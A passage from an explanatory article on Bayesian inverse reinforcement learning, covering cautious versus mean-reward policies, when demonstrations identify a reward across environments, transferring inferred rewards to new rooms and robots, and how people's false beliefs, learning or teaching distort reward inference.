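| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Optimal for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

With ValueWalk, the cautious policy lowered the average return over the posterior by 4.4 points and raised the return in the worst tenth by 2.2. The return under the true reward hardly changed. With QVIRL, the cautious policy lowered the average by 16.8 points and raised the worst tenth by only 0.7, well within the margin of error. Bajgar and colleagues infer that QVIRL represents the tail of the posterior less accurately than its mean. In this test, optimizing the mean reward was the better choice for a robot that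 uses QVIRL.

They also write that optimising CVaR lowered the average return for all methods, but in their own results AVRIL's average return rose from 5.4 to 27.1, and its return under the true reward rose from −22.2 to 36.7. AVRIL's mean policy was worse than acting at random, so there was no good average performance to lose.

ValueWalk's mean policy has an average return of 112 over the posterior but only 75 under the true reward. If the prior described the grids correctly, the predicted and actual returns would agree on average over many grids, at least before rescaling. The rescaling may explain part of the gap, because Bajgar and colleagues divided by a different amount for each grid. The prior may also explain part of it, because the program that generated the grids made the task end at the squares with the highest rewards, but the prior treated these terminal squares like any others.

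The policy that is optimal for the true reward averages only 64 over the posterior and −4.1 in its worst tenth. The demonstrations missed most of the squares, and under the posterior, those squares have a substantial probability of negative rewards. The optimal policy crosses them because it was planned with the true rewards and some of those squares are good. A robot that has seen only the demonstrations can't distinguish that policy from a reckless one. If it is cautious, it will avoid the unfamiliar squares, including the best ones.

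## Using the inferred reward in a new environment

So far the robot has planned in the room where it watched the person. To replay the task somewhere else, it keeps its posterior over reward functions, swaps in new transition probabilities and plans again:

1. Infer the posterior from the recordings, using transition probabilities that describe how the person moves in the person's room.
2. Write down new transition probabilities that describe how the robot moves in the new room.
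3. Solve the Bellman equation with the new probabilities, either for the posterior mean reward or for one of the cautious objectives.
4. If the room changes again, return to step 2.

The 2007 theorem still applies, so planning for the mean reward gives the highest average value in the new room too.

Step 1 has to use the person's way of moving, even if the robot has a different body. Suppose the robot is too wide for the gap beside the island, so a step into the gap leaves it at the sink. For the robot, that step is worth 6.56 and the step towards the stove 7.29. If the robot used these values to interpret the recording, it would calculate that a person with β = 5 who wants the mug in the rack enters the gap only 2.5% of the time, when the correct figure is 98%. It would then lower the probability of the correct reward because the person entered the gap, even though that step was sensible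 for the person.

Ramachandran and Amir argued for inferring rewards partly because a reward is the most "transferable" description of a task. But they left open how well an inferred reward would work if the demonstrator and the learner had different transition probabilities. This depends on how much of the reward the demonstrations determine.

### What unlimited demonstrations leave open

Suppose the robot has watched long enough to know the exact probability of every action in every state, and that it also knows β. Under the softmax, the ratio of the probabilities of actions a and b in state s is exp(β(Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b))). The robot can therefore work out the differences between the Q*-values within each state, but not their level. Subtracting a number Φ(s) from every Q*-value in state s leaves the behaviour unchanged, and this number can be different for each state.

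Running the Bellman equation backwards, as ValueWalk does, gives the reward that belongs to the changed values:

R′(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) − γ E[max Q*(s′,a′) − Φ(s′)] = R(s,a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

E is the expectation over the next state s′. Every choice of Φ gives a reward that explains the behaviour exactly as well as the true one. The person gains γΦ(s′) on entering state s′ and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later. Discounting multiplies that later loss by γ, so the two amounts cancel.

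In a small example with γ = 0.9, action a in state s gives a reward of 1 and leads to x, while action b gives 0 and leads to y. All other rewards are zero, and the task ends after x or y. If Φ(x) = −10 and Φ is zero everywhere else, the reward for a becomes 1 − 9 = −8, and the reward for leaving x becomes 10. The value of a is −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1, as before, so a person with β = 1 takes a 73% of the time under either reward function.

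In the new room, a leads to y. Under the true reward, a is still worth 1 and b is worth 0. Under the other reward, a is worth −8, because the person never reaches x to collect the 10. A robot that planned for this reward would choose b, even though the reward fitted the demonstrations perfectly.

A Bayesian robot keeps both rewards and all the others that fit, and weights them by its prior. Suppose it gives the four rewards (for a, for b, for leaving x and for leaving y) independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. From unlimited demonstrations, it learns only that a is worth exactly 1 more than b in the first room. The posterior mean of the reward for a is 0.55 higher than that for b, so a robot that plans for the mean reward makes the right choice in the new room. But the standard deviation of that difference is 4.7, so the robot is only 55% sure that a is better. More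 demonstrations in the first room wouldn't raise that figure, but the robot can calculate it before it acts.

The example fails because the −9 is attached to the action and not to its result. If the penalty applied on arriving in x, whichever action led there, it would disappear in the new room and a would be worth 1 again. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping, which adds penalties of this kind and offsets them with later rewards, doesn't change the best policy in any environment. The robot can't tell from the demonstrations whether the penalty comes from the action or from arriving in x, because in the first room a always leads to x.

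*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes this second ambiguity by letting the reward depend on the next state as well. Behaviour depends only on an action's average reward over its possible next states, so one can lower the reward for one outcome and raise it for another without changing behaviour, as long as the average stays the same. The paper calls this S′-redistribution. Together with potential shaping, it accounts for all the ambiguity about the reward that remains after observing a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour.

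Suppose the step out of the gap reaches the rack four times in five, and the true reward is 5 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails. The average reward is 4. A reward of 0 for success and 20 for failure has the same average. If someone widens the gap so that the step always succeeds, the average becomes 5 under the true reward and 0 under the other. Whenever an action's outcomes have different probabilities in two rooms, some reward matches the true average in the old room and has any average we choose in the new one. Only the prior can make such rewards unlikely. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier analyses missed this part of the problem because they let rewards depend only on the state or on the state and action.

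### Watching in a second environment

Suppose the person also demonstrates in the room where a leads to y. Both actions lead to the same place, so the choice depends only on the immediate reward for each action, and the person takes a 73% of the time. Under the reward of −8, the person would take a 0.03% of the time. Seeing the person choose a once in the second room therefore multiplies the odds of the true reward over the reward of −8 by about 2,200.

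In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out when a second environment is enough. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The behaviour gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves n unknowns, the values of Φ in each state. A second environment adds another n unknowns, but because the reward must be the same in both, there are nk equations for the 2n unknowns. If the two environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant added to every reward value.

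Cao and colleagues assume a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. This person's choices follow a softmax over slightly different values from those of a Boltzmann-rational person, but the unknowns enter the equations in the same way, so the count is the same.

Two people in one room can also be enough if one is more patient. With γ = 0.5 and the reward of −8, a is worth −8 + 5 = −3, so the less patient person would prefer b, whereas under the true reward both people prefer a. A deadline has a similar effect, because nothing follows the last step and the person's choice there reflects only immediate rewards. Cao and colleagues proved that observing one person can be enough if the task has a fixed number of steps, the robot knows the reward for the final state, and the person can reach every state by sufficiently varied routes. However, the robot would have to know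 each person's discount factor or deadline, which people rarely state.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition on the two environments into a test that a program can run. For each action a, they write the two matrices

I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ

side by side, where T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ hold the transition probabilities of that action in the two environments. They then stack these pairs for all the actions. The two experts' behaviour determines the reward up to a constant exactly when the stack has rank 2n − 1, meaning that it contains 2n − 1 independent equations.

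The test used a grid of 100 squares where a move sometimes went to a random neighbouring square, with probability 0.4 in one version and 0.2 in the other. This difference in noise was enough for the program to recover the reward up to a constant. A difference in the discount factor alone was also enough.

The same result implies that a robot that has watched an expert in only the first version of the grid may behave wrongly in the second. If watching an expert in the second version narrows down the reward, then some rewards that fit the first version perfectly must give the wrong behaviour in the second. Without restrictions on the reward, even unlimited demonstrations at one noise level don't guarantee good behaviour at another.

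The test requires accurate transition probabilities, because small errors can make dependent equations look independent. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin. With four actions and γ = 0.9, a measure of how far the stack is from losing another independent equation must be more than 2.55 times the error in the transition matrices. Cao and colleagues also note that small errors in the estimated behaviour can cause large errors in the reward if two environments are nearly the same.

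### Transfer without knowing the whole reward

A robot doesn't always need to know the whole reward. Suppose the reward might include a bonus for rain. The person can't affect the weather, so the bonus never changes what the person does, in any room. Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of experts can determine the reward when there is such an exogenous variable, one that develops independently of the actions and the other variables. The robot can't affect the weather either, so not knowing about the bonus does no harm.

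According to Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity is harmless when all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use, which for replay is planning in one particular new environment. Rolland and colleagues also give an exact condition for this. A reward inferred from two environments is certain to work in a third if an expert's demonstration in the third would add no information about the reward. A program can check this without that demonstration by adding the third environment to the stack of matrices and testing whether the number of undetermined directions stays the same.

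Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid where wind pushed the agent one extra square in a random direction. The program never fully determined the reward, but after it had seen four experts, each with a different distribution of winds, the reward it inferred gave the optimal policy under a new distribution. Further experts added nothing. Rolland and colleagues suspect that the number of experts needed depends on how many directions the wind can blow in.

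The other test used a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The model had 400 states, so the reward would have been determined up to a constant if the matrix had a rank of 799, but its rank was only 552. Even so, observing firms whose productivity shocks had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04 was enough to predict the behaviour of a firm whose shocks had a standard deviation of 0.6.

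### Rewards on states or known features

Restricting the form of the reward can also reduce the ambiguity. In the example with a and b, suppose the robot assumes that rewards depend only on the state. Then a and b give the same reward, so the person must prefer a because x is better than y, and the −8 is impossible. But this assumption is false in the example, where a itself gives a reward of 1, and a robot that made it would be indifferent in the new room.

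Cao and colleagues show that if the reward depends only on the state and the outcome of every action is certain, the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. Two states are linked if the person can reach either of them in one step from the same state.

The corridor of five cells fails this test if the person has to step left or right every time and the task never ends. From cell 3, the person can reach cells 2 and 4, so those two are linked, but no link connects an even cell to an odd one. We can therefore add 9 to the reward of every odd cell and subtract 10 from every even one. Starting from an odd cell, the changes add up to 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 over every two steps. Starting from an even cell, they total −10. Neither total depends on what the person does, so the person's behaviour stays the same. But a robot that can stand still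 would stop on an odd cell and collect the extra 9 at every step. If the person can stand still too, each cell is linked to its neighbours and the ambiguity disappears.

A designer can check whether a reward that depends only on the state is plausible. Such a reward has to satisfy an equation for every state and action, with only one unknown per state, so most behaviour doesn't fit any such reward. If the person avoids lifting heavy pans, for example, the equations will probably have no solution. But a real conflict may be hard to tell from noise when the recordings are finite.

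A reward that is a weighted sum of known features has even fewer unknowns. Rolland and colleagues used three features in the model of the firm: sales, the remaining capital and the amount invested. Two observed firms were enough to determine the reward exactly, including the constant, and the program found the correct weights of 1, 1 and −1. But the designer had to supply the right features. A kitchen robot given a feature for the mug's position in the room but none for the rack would learn a precise weight for the wrong feature.

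Even with a feature for the rack, the person has to demonstrate at least once with the rack somewhere else, because the theorems above assume that the robot sees the person's behaviour in every state.

### Choosing the environments

A robot that can rearrange the room can look for the arrangement that would teach it most. Kleine Buening and colleagues developed a method for this called ED-BIRL, short for environment design for Bayesian IRL. In each round, the program does the following:

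1. Sample reward functions from the current posterior.
2. For each available environment, find the policy with the lowest average regret over the samples.
3. Choose the environment where even that policy has the highest average regret.
4. Record the person there and update the posterior.

The likelihood is still a product over the recorded steps, but each step uses the Q*-values for the environment where it took place.

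In the example with a and b, suppose the robot gives the true reward and the reward of −8 a probability of 0.5 each. In the first room, a is best under both, so choosing it has an average regret of 0 and the robot would learn nothing from that room. In the second room, choosing a has a regret of 0 under the true reward and 8 under the other, for an average of 4. Choosing b has regrets of 1 and 0, for an average of 0.5. The program picks the second room because even the best policy there, choosing b, has an average regret above 0.

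If the highest regret in step 3 is zero for the exact posterior, the mean reward gives an optimal policy in every available environment. This answers the question from 2007 for those environments, provided the posterior doesn't exclude the true reward. The guarantee doesn't cover environments outside that set.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested ED-BIRL in a maze with three goal squares worth 1 each and strips of lava worth −1. The program could add or move obstacles, and it received two expert trajectories in each maze. After three rounds, or six trajectories, it had found all three goals and the lava strips. With the original maze in every round, Bayesian IRL found only the nearest goal, because the expert had no reason to go anywhere else. Mazes with randomly placed obstacles also failed to reveal all three goals, and some had no route to any goal. In a second version of the maze, ED-BIRL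 again found all three goals but only some of the lava, while each of the other approaches found one goal.

They also generated decision problems with 50 states and four actions, and tested the inferred rewards in 500 environments with altered transition probabilities. ED-BIRL did better than both random selection and repeated demonstrations in the original environment. It did slightly better even when tested in the original environment, so varied demonstrations seem to be more informative as well as more robust. These results are averages over only five generated problems.

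ED-BIRL is too slow for large problems, so for continuous control Kleine Buening and colleagues built ED-AIRL on adversarial IRL, which trains a reward network to tell the expert's behaviour from the robot's. In place of a posterior, ED-AIRL uses one reward estimate from each environment. It picks the environment where these estimates differ most in how they rate the current best reward's policy. The researchers gave each method 50 expert trajectories and tested the results in ten environments with extra walls, different gravity or altered bodies. The table gives the average return on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

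| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED-AIRL, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Adversarial IRL, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Adversarial IRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer are simulated bodies that have to move forward. Rewards inferred from several environments worked better than rewards inferred from one in nearly every case. Choosing the environments carefully helped in the maze and for Swimmer, but choosing them at random worked about as well for Hopper and HalfCheetah. Behaviour cloning failed on three of the four tasks but did far better than every IRL method on the remaining one, where changes in gravity and body shape evidently didn't affect which movements worked.

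In the maze, adding more trajectories from one environment hardly improved adversarial IRL, while ED-AIRL improved until it levelled off at about 65% of expert performance after 25 trajectories. ED-AIRL requires a lot of computation, because the number of policies it has to train grows with the square of the number of rounds.

### Features that never appeared

Choosing among the available rooms doesn't help the robot learn about a feature that none of them contains. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, one of which marks squares with a rug, and the person's kitchen has no rug. No policy in that kitchen crosses a rug square, so the rug's weight doesn't affect any Q*-value or the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the rug's weight equals the prior, however long the robot watches.

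This applies only to things that are absent or out of reach. If the kitchen has a rug and the person walks around it, the detour is evidence about the reward for stepping on the rug.

Suppose the prior for the rug's weight is uniform between −10 and 10. The mean is 0, so a robot that plans for the mean reward treats an unfamiliar rug like bare floor. In the worst tenth of the prior, the average weight is −9. A robot that considers only that tenth will accept a detour that loses up to 9 units of reward for each rug square it avoids. Both robots have the same information, so the difference comes entirely from the objective and the prior.

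*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) deals with a similar problem, in which a designer writes down a reward instead of demonstrating the task. In the paper's example, the designer has grass, dirt and a target in mind and tunes the reward until the robot behaves well on such terrain. The robot then encounters lava, which the designer forgot. If it takes the written reward literally, it will treat lava as neutral and may drive across it.

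They treat the written reward as evidence about the designer's true aim. If the true weights are w, the designer writes weights w̃ with probability proportional to

exp(β w · μ(w̃))

where μ(w̃) holds the feature totals that the robot would collect in the designer's environment if it planned for w̃. The designer is therefore Boltzmann-rational in choosing a reward, as the person in Bayesian IRL is in choosing actions. The environment contains no lava, so the lava total is zero for every w̃ and the posterior for its weight is the prior. The robot then samples weights from the posterior and plans for the worst of them, which makes it go round the lava.

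The robot needs a feature that distinguishes lava from dirt, or this method won't detect anything new. The robot also can't distinguish dangerous novelties from useful ones, so it would avoid a harmless rug too. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) instead has the program search for environments where the written reward might fail, so that the designer can correct it before the robot is deployed.

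### Trials on physical robots

Researchers have tested most of these methods only in simulation. *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Chung, Friesen and colleagues, 2015) uses a real robot arm to study learners whose bodies differ from the demonstrator's. The idea came from experiments in which children watched adults pull apart a barbell-shaped toy with their hands. Children who couldn't grasp the end of an oversized one held one end and clasped the other between their knees.

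The robot had a gripper and a depth camera above a table. It handled a toy pear, a toy lemon and a miniature broiled chicken, each of which could be on the left side of the table, on the right side or off the table. Its six actions were placing or pushing an object to each of these areas. To learn its own transition probabilities, it tried each action ten times for each object and starting area. After watching a person move an object, it used Bayes' theorem to infer the goal area and chose the action most likely to get the object there.

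The most probable goal was correct for all 12 movements tested. This inference was easy because the camera showed where the object had ended up and the possible goals were the same three areas. The choice of action is more interesting, and the table compares a robot that copies the person's type of action with one that picks its own action for the inferred goal.

| Object | Copies a placing action | Copies a pushing action | Picks its own action for the goal |
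|---|---|---|---|
| Pear | 22.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Lemon | 52.5% | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| Chicken | 65.0% | 72.5% | 80.0% |

The gripper was bad at placing the pear, so a robot that knew only the goal could do much better by pushing it. However, Chung and colleagues calculated these success rates from the learned transition probabilities rather than measuring them in new trials. The robot also inferred a goal for a single step rather than a reward function for a whole task. It interpreted the person's movements using its own transition probabilities, which could have misled it in a harder task, as in the example of the robot that is too wide for the gap.

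Okal and Arras (2016) used a method closer to the 2007 one in *Learning Socially Normative Robot Navigation Behaviors with Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A robot that drives among people shouldn't cut between two friends who are talking, even if that is the shortest route. Okal and Arras represented the space around the people as a graph of possible paths and extended Bayesian IRL to work with trajectories sampled from that graph. They tested the method on a real robot and in a large pedestrian simulator. The same simple features were enough to learn several styles of navigation, which differed in how closely they followed social norms. Pedestrians rarely stand in the same place twice, so the robot has to replan for a new layout almost every time it moves.

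Bajgar and colleagues point out that work bringing IRL to real-world scale, including route planning in Google Maps and driving in heavy traffic, generally keeps only one reward estimate. (They also list Okal and Arras's paper under non-Bayesian IRL, despite its title.) Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, inferred drivers' preferences from the routes they took, on a road network with hundreds of millions of states, and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16–24%. Phan-Minh and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on more than 500 hours of human driving in Las Vegas. Their car generated several paths, removed the unsafe ones with a separate filter and used the learned reward to rank the rest.

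Both systems constantly reuse a reward in new situations, since every destination and every arrangement of traffic is a new planning problem. One estimate can be enough for them partly because their demonstrations cover so many situations that few plausible rewards fit them all. The car also doesn't rely on the learned reward alone for safety. A household robot that has watched one person in one kitchen has neither advantage, so the case for keeping the whole posterior is stronger. But until recently, Bayesian IRL worked only on small problems, and the robot still needs a model of the new room to replan.

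Most robot developers in 2025 and 2026 have avoided that requirement by copying on a large scale. They record people operating robots by remote control and train large vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The robotics company Physical Intelligence (2025) reported in *π0.5* that a model trained this way could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. That data included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. Training on such varied data can let a copied policy handle a rack in an unfamiliar place, but the policy has no explicit reward that anyone could inspect and no posterior showing which aims remain plausible given the recordings.

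## When people do not act as the model assumes

A robot that reproduces a task in a new room relies on the softmax model used to infer the reward from the person's actions. The model allows for mistakes but treats them as random and independent of each other. People also make the same mistake repeatedly, sometimes because they hold false beliefs about the room and sometimes because they don't yet know what they like.

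### Random slips and repeated mistakes

Suppose the robot is comparing two rewards for the kitchen, with β = 1. Both give 10 for the mug being in the rack, and the second also gives 1 for being at the stove. At the sink, someone with the first reward chooses the long way past the stove 31% of the time, compared with 52% for someone with the second.

If the person has the first reward and slips at random, about three trips in ten will go the long way, past the stove. Seven trips through the gap and three past the stove multiply the odds of the first reward by 2.75. Further trips will usually raise the odds more, because the model allows for about that many slips.

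Suppose the person has the first reward but wrongly believes something is blocking the gap, and so takes the long way on all ten trips. These trips multiply the odds of the second reward by 198. A robot that started 99% sure of the first reward would end up 67% sure that the person likes being at the stove.

Lowering β only delays the error. At β = 0.1, ten trips multiply the odds by 1.6, but about 115 trips multiply them by 198. The robot needs a better model of how the person chooses. If the model includes the person's expectation that a step towards the gap will leave them at the sink, the long way is sensible under either reward, and ten trips at β = 1 multiply the odds by only 1.3.

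### False beliefs about how things work

To use that better model, the robot has to find out what the person believes. Ordinary IRL infers the reward from known transition probabilities. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) first did the reverse, using tasks whose reward was already known. From a person's actions in these tasks, their program inferred the transition probabilities the person seemed to have in mind, meaning those that would make the actions close to optimal. It then kept these beliefs fixed and used them to infer the reward in new tasks.

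The program needs several known tasks, because with only one it could explain any behaviour by assuming that the person expects every action to lead straight to the goal.

In a simulated grid, the demonstrators had false beliefs about where their moves would take them. An IRL program that assumed correct beliefs failed to learn their rewards, while the two-stage method recovered them accurately. Another program, which estimated the beliefs and the reward at the same time, did better than a random policy but much worse than the two-stage method.

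Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and their key presses fit a slower version of the game better than the real one. To help them, the program worked out where each key press would have taken the craft in the slower game, then took the action that came closest to this in the real one. With this help, players had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale of 1 to 7.

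The improvement shows that the slower model was useful, but not that the players believed the game ran that slowly. A player who knew the game's exact speed but reacted slowly might press the same keys. The evidence that the method improves reward inference comes only from the simulated grid, because the program never inferred a reward from the human players.

### People who are still learning what they like

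A person can know exactly how their kitchen works without yet knowing their own preferences. Someone who has just moved in might keep the mugs on a shelf for a week before trying the rack. A robot that assumes the person's preferences are already settled would treat that week as strong evidence that they prefer the shelf.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies the simplest version of this problem. In a multi-armed bandit, someone chooses repeatedly among options whose average payoffs are unknown at the start. The options are called arms, after the levers of slot machines. In each round of the assistive version, the person suggests an arm, and the robot pulls that arm or another one. The person then observes the payoff, but the robot doesn't.

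If the person already knows the best arm and suggests it more often than any other, the robot can keep its total expected regret finite, however long the game lasts, by pulling whichever arm the person has suggested most often.

This strategy can fail permanently if the person is a greedy learner, who always suggests the arm with the best average payoff so far. Suppose the rack is better than the shelf on average, but a mug chips the first time someone uses the rack. The person then keeps suggesting the shelf, the robot keeps choosing it, and nobody tries the rack again. Chan and colleagues proved that the pair can get stuck like this with positive probability. A greedy learner can also get stuck alone, so the proof shows that the robot can fail to help, not that it makes things worse. The robot can avoid this problem by trying every arm from time to time, but less and less often. The person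 then sees enough payoffs to learn which arm is best, and the robot can rely on the suggestions.

Simulations showed that a wrong assumption can also do harm. Each game had four arms and 50 rounds, with payoffs of 0 or 1. The table gives the change in total reward when a robot helped each of five simulated learners.

| How the person learns | Robot has the correct model | Robot assumes the person knows the best arm |
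|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a payoff of 1, switches after 0 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm with the probability that it is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might be good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A person who stays with an arm after a win and switches after a loss does badly alone, because they never settle on one arm, but gains the most from the robot's help. Each suggestion they make reveals the last payoff, so the robot can work out everything the person has seen. In theory, the pair can then do as well as the best possible player.

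The model is much simpler than a household task. Choosing an arm doesn't change the situation in the next round, whereas a step in an MDP does, and Chan and colleagues didn't test real people. Modeling the person's learning wrongly can be as bad as ignoring it. A robot trained to help the near-optimal learner caused a loss of 2.21 for the learner who stays or switches. The results are more useful as a warning than as a method, since nobody knows how a given person learns.

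Few researchers have built on this model. Developers of language models instead fit a reward model to people's comparisons between answers, usually without representing what those people have yet to find out. This is much easier to compute, but it doesn't solve the problem that a person's early choices may be experiments. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) addresses this problem with weaker assumptions about the person. It also tries to learn the reward itself, whereas Chan and colleagues aimed only to help the person.

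### Options the person did not have or notice

The softmax compares the chosen action with every other available action, so the robot needs to know which actions the person was choosing among. Suppose a guest leaves five mugs on the counter because they don't know about the cupboard. The robot, which counts the cupboard as an option, is comparing a reward that makes the cupboard better than the counter by 1 with a second reward that makes it worse by 1. With β = 1, each mug left on the counter multiplies the odds of the second reward by e, or about 2.7, so five mugs multiply them by about 148. If the robot had listed the counter as the only option, the guest's choice would have had a probability of 1 under both rewards and provided no evidence.

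*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies such errors, which can be catastrophic. The opposite error, leaving out an option that the guest considered and rejected, is usually milder because the robot mainly loses the evidence from that rejection.

A person may have seen a cupboard earlier but not be thinking of it now, which makes it harder to list what they are taking into account. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) includes attention in the model of the person's planning and presents a method for estimating the resulting biases from behaviour.

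### People who show a task instead of doing it

A person who knows that a robot is watching may act differently in order to help it learn. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, modelled such a teacher as someone who chooses a path with probability

P(path | R) ∝ P(R | path)^α

Here P(R | path) is the posterior that an ordinary Bayesian IRL observer would compute after watching that path. The teacher therefore prefers paths that would make the observer confident of the right reward, and a larger α strengthens this preference.

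In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. The researchers told some participants to reach a given goal and others to show a partner where it was. When the goal was up and to the right, going right first took as many steps as going up first. But a move to the right could also have been towards another goal at the lower right, so going up first was the clearer signal. Out of three trials for each of two goals, participants who were showing the goal took the clearer path 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 for those who were only trying to reach it.

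The second experiment had a more complicated reward. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or cost two points, and the 58 participants knew which were which. Those in the "show" group also knew that another person would watch them and apply the lesson to a different grid. They walked over more kinds of safe tile than the "do" group and looped back and forth between them, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10. A robot that assumed efficient behaviour would have to treat those loops as mistakes or as evidence that the tiles were rewarding.

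Even so, a standard IRL algorithm that did not account for the teaching learned the tiles' values more accurately from people who were showing. One reason may be that Ho and colleagues didn't allow it to give any coloured tile a positive reward. Without that restriction, the algorithm might have inferred from the loops that visiting safe tiles was rewarding in itself.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate aims from errors

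People can depart from the model in many ways. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that a robot can't infer from recorded behaviour alone both what a person wants and how they err.

One model describes a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's biases and false beliefs. One possible planner ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy, so every reward is compatible with every behaviour. There is therefore always some reward under which the robot's regret is at least half of the largest regret possible, whatever policy it chooses.

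Suppose a person always takes the mug past the stove. Besides the explanations already considered, three empty ones fit the behaviour perfectly:

- The person wants nothing and would walk past the stove whatever their reward was.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action they in fact take, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for each action they in fact take, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

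Watching the person in other rooms doesn't rule out any of these three explanations. Even a complete list of what the person would do in every possible room describes only their behaviour, and all three explanations fit that behaviour.

Scientists often settle such cases by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Running any correct planner on its reward produces the person's behaviour, so the program for a correct pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program that outputs that behaviour. Each empty explanation adds only a few instructions to that shortest program, so all three are among the simplest.

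Preferring simpler explanations also does little to distinguish a reward from its opposite. Given any correct pair of planner and reward, one can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back, which adds only a few instructions. Someone who puts mugs in the rack could then be described either as wanting them there and planning well, or as hating them there and planning as badly as possible.

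This second argument is weak because "a few more instructions" can matter to a Bayesian. If each extra bit of program length halves the prior probability, an explanation ten bits longer is 1,024 times less probable. A simplicity prior might therefore favour the sensible planner over its reverse. But it wouldn't favour a realistic account of the person over the three empty explanations if that account is much longer than all of them.

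Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last claim as a conjecture. They point out that a realistic account must specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear the arguments. These are reasons to expect a long program, but it is hard to see how anyone could measure its length.

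Bayesian IRL avoids the theorem by choosing the planner in advance. The softmax is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a "normative assumption", a judgement about what counts as approximately rational that can't be inferred from behaviour, however much is observed. The posterior can still be useful, but the robot's confidence depends on an assumption that the recordings can't fully test.

### What weaker assumptions and other evidence can do

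The assumption about how people act can be fairly weak if the robot only needs to identify the best actions. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate proved that a softmax model leads to a reward with the right optimal policies even if the person's action probabilities don't follow a softmax, as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. The result assumes unlimited recordings and the correct transition probabilities and discount factor.

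Most random slips satisfy this condition. A false belief that the gap is blocked doesn't, because the person then takes the worse route most often. The theorem also covers only the optimal behaviour in the room where the person demonstrated. A robot that is too wide for the gap can't follow the best route there and needs to know how the other routes rank. Skalse and Abate showed that the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly only if the person follows a softmax, although the assumed β may be wrong.

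Other evidence can replace some of the assumptions. Reddy and colleagues could infer players' beliefs because they knew a game's goal from its instructions, although they still had to assume that the players wanted to achieve it. Psychologists similarly pay participants for correct answers so that they can treat the remaining errors as biases.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest examining how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has very good cards, but Bob is betting so confidently that he may have better ones. Alice calls the bet. She may want to win and be judging by her cards, or she may want Bob to win and be judging by his confidence. If she wants to win, she calls when she estimates her chance of winning is above 50%. If she wants Bob to win, she calls when she estimates it is below 50%. Someone who could read her algorithm could tell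 which she was doing, provided they knew what its variables meant. That would be hard to know for a human brain, and a household robot couldn't read the algorithm anyway. The robot could more easily ask Alice, or watch her play when she knows Bob's cards, but it would still need assumptions to interpret what it learned.

### How small errors distort the reward

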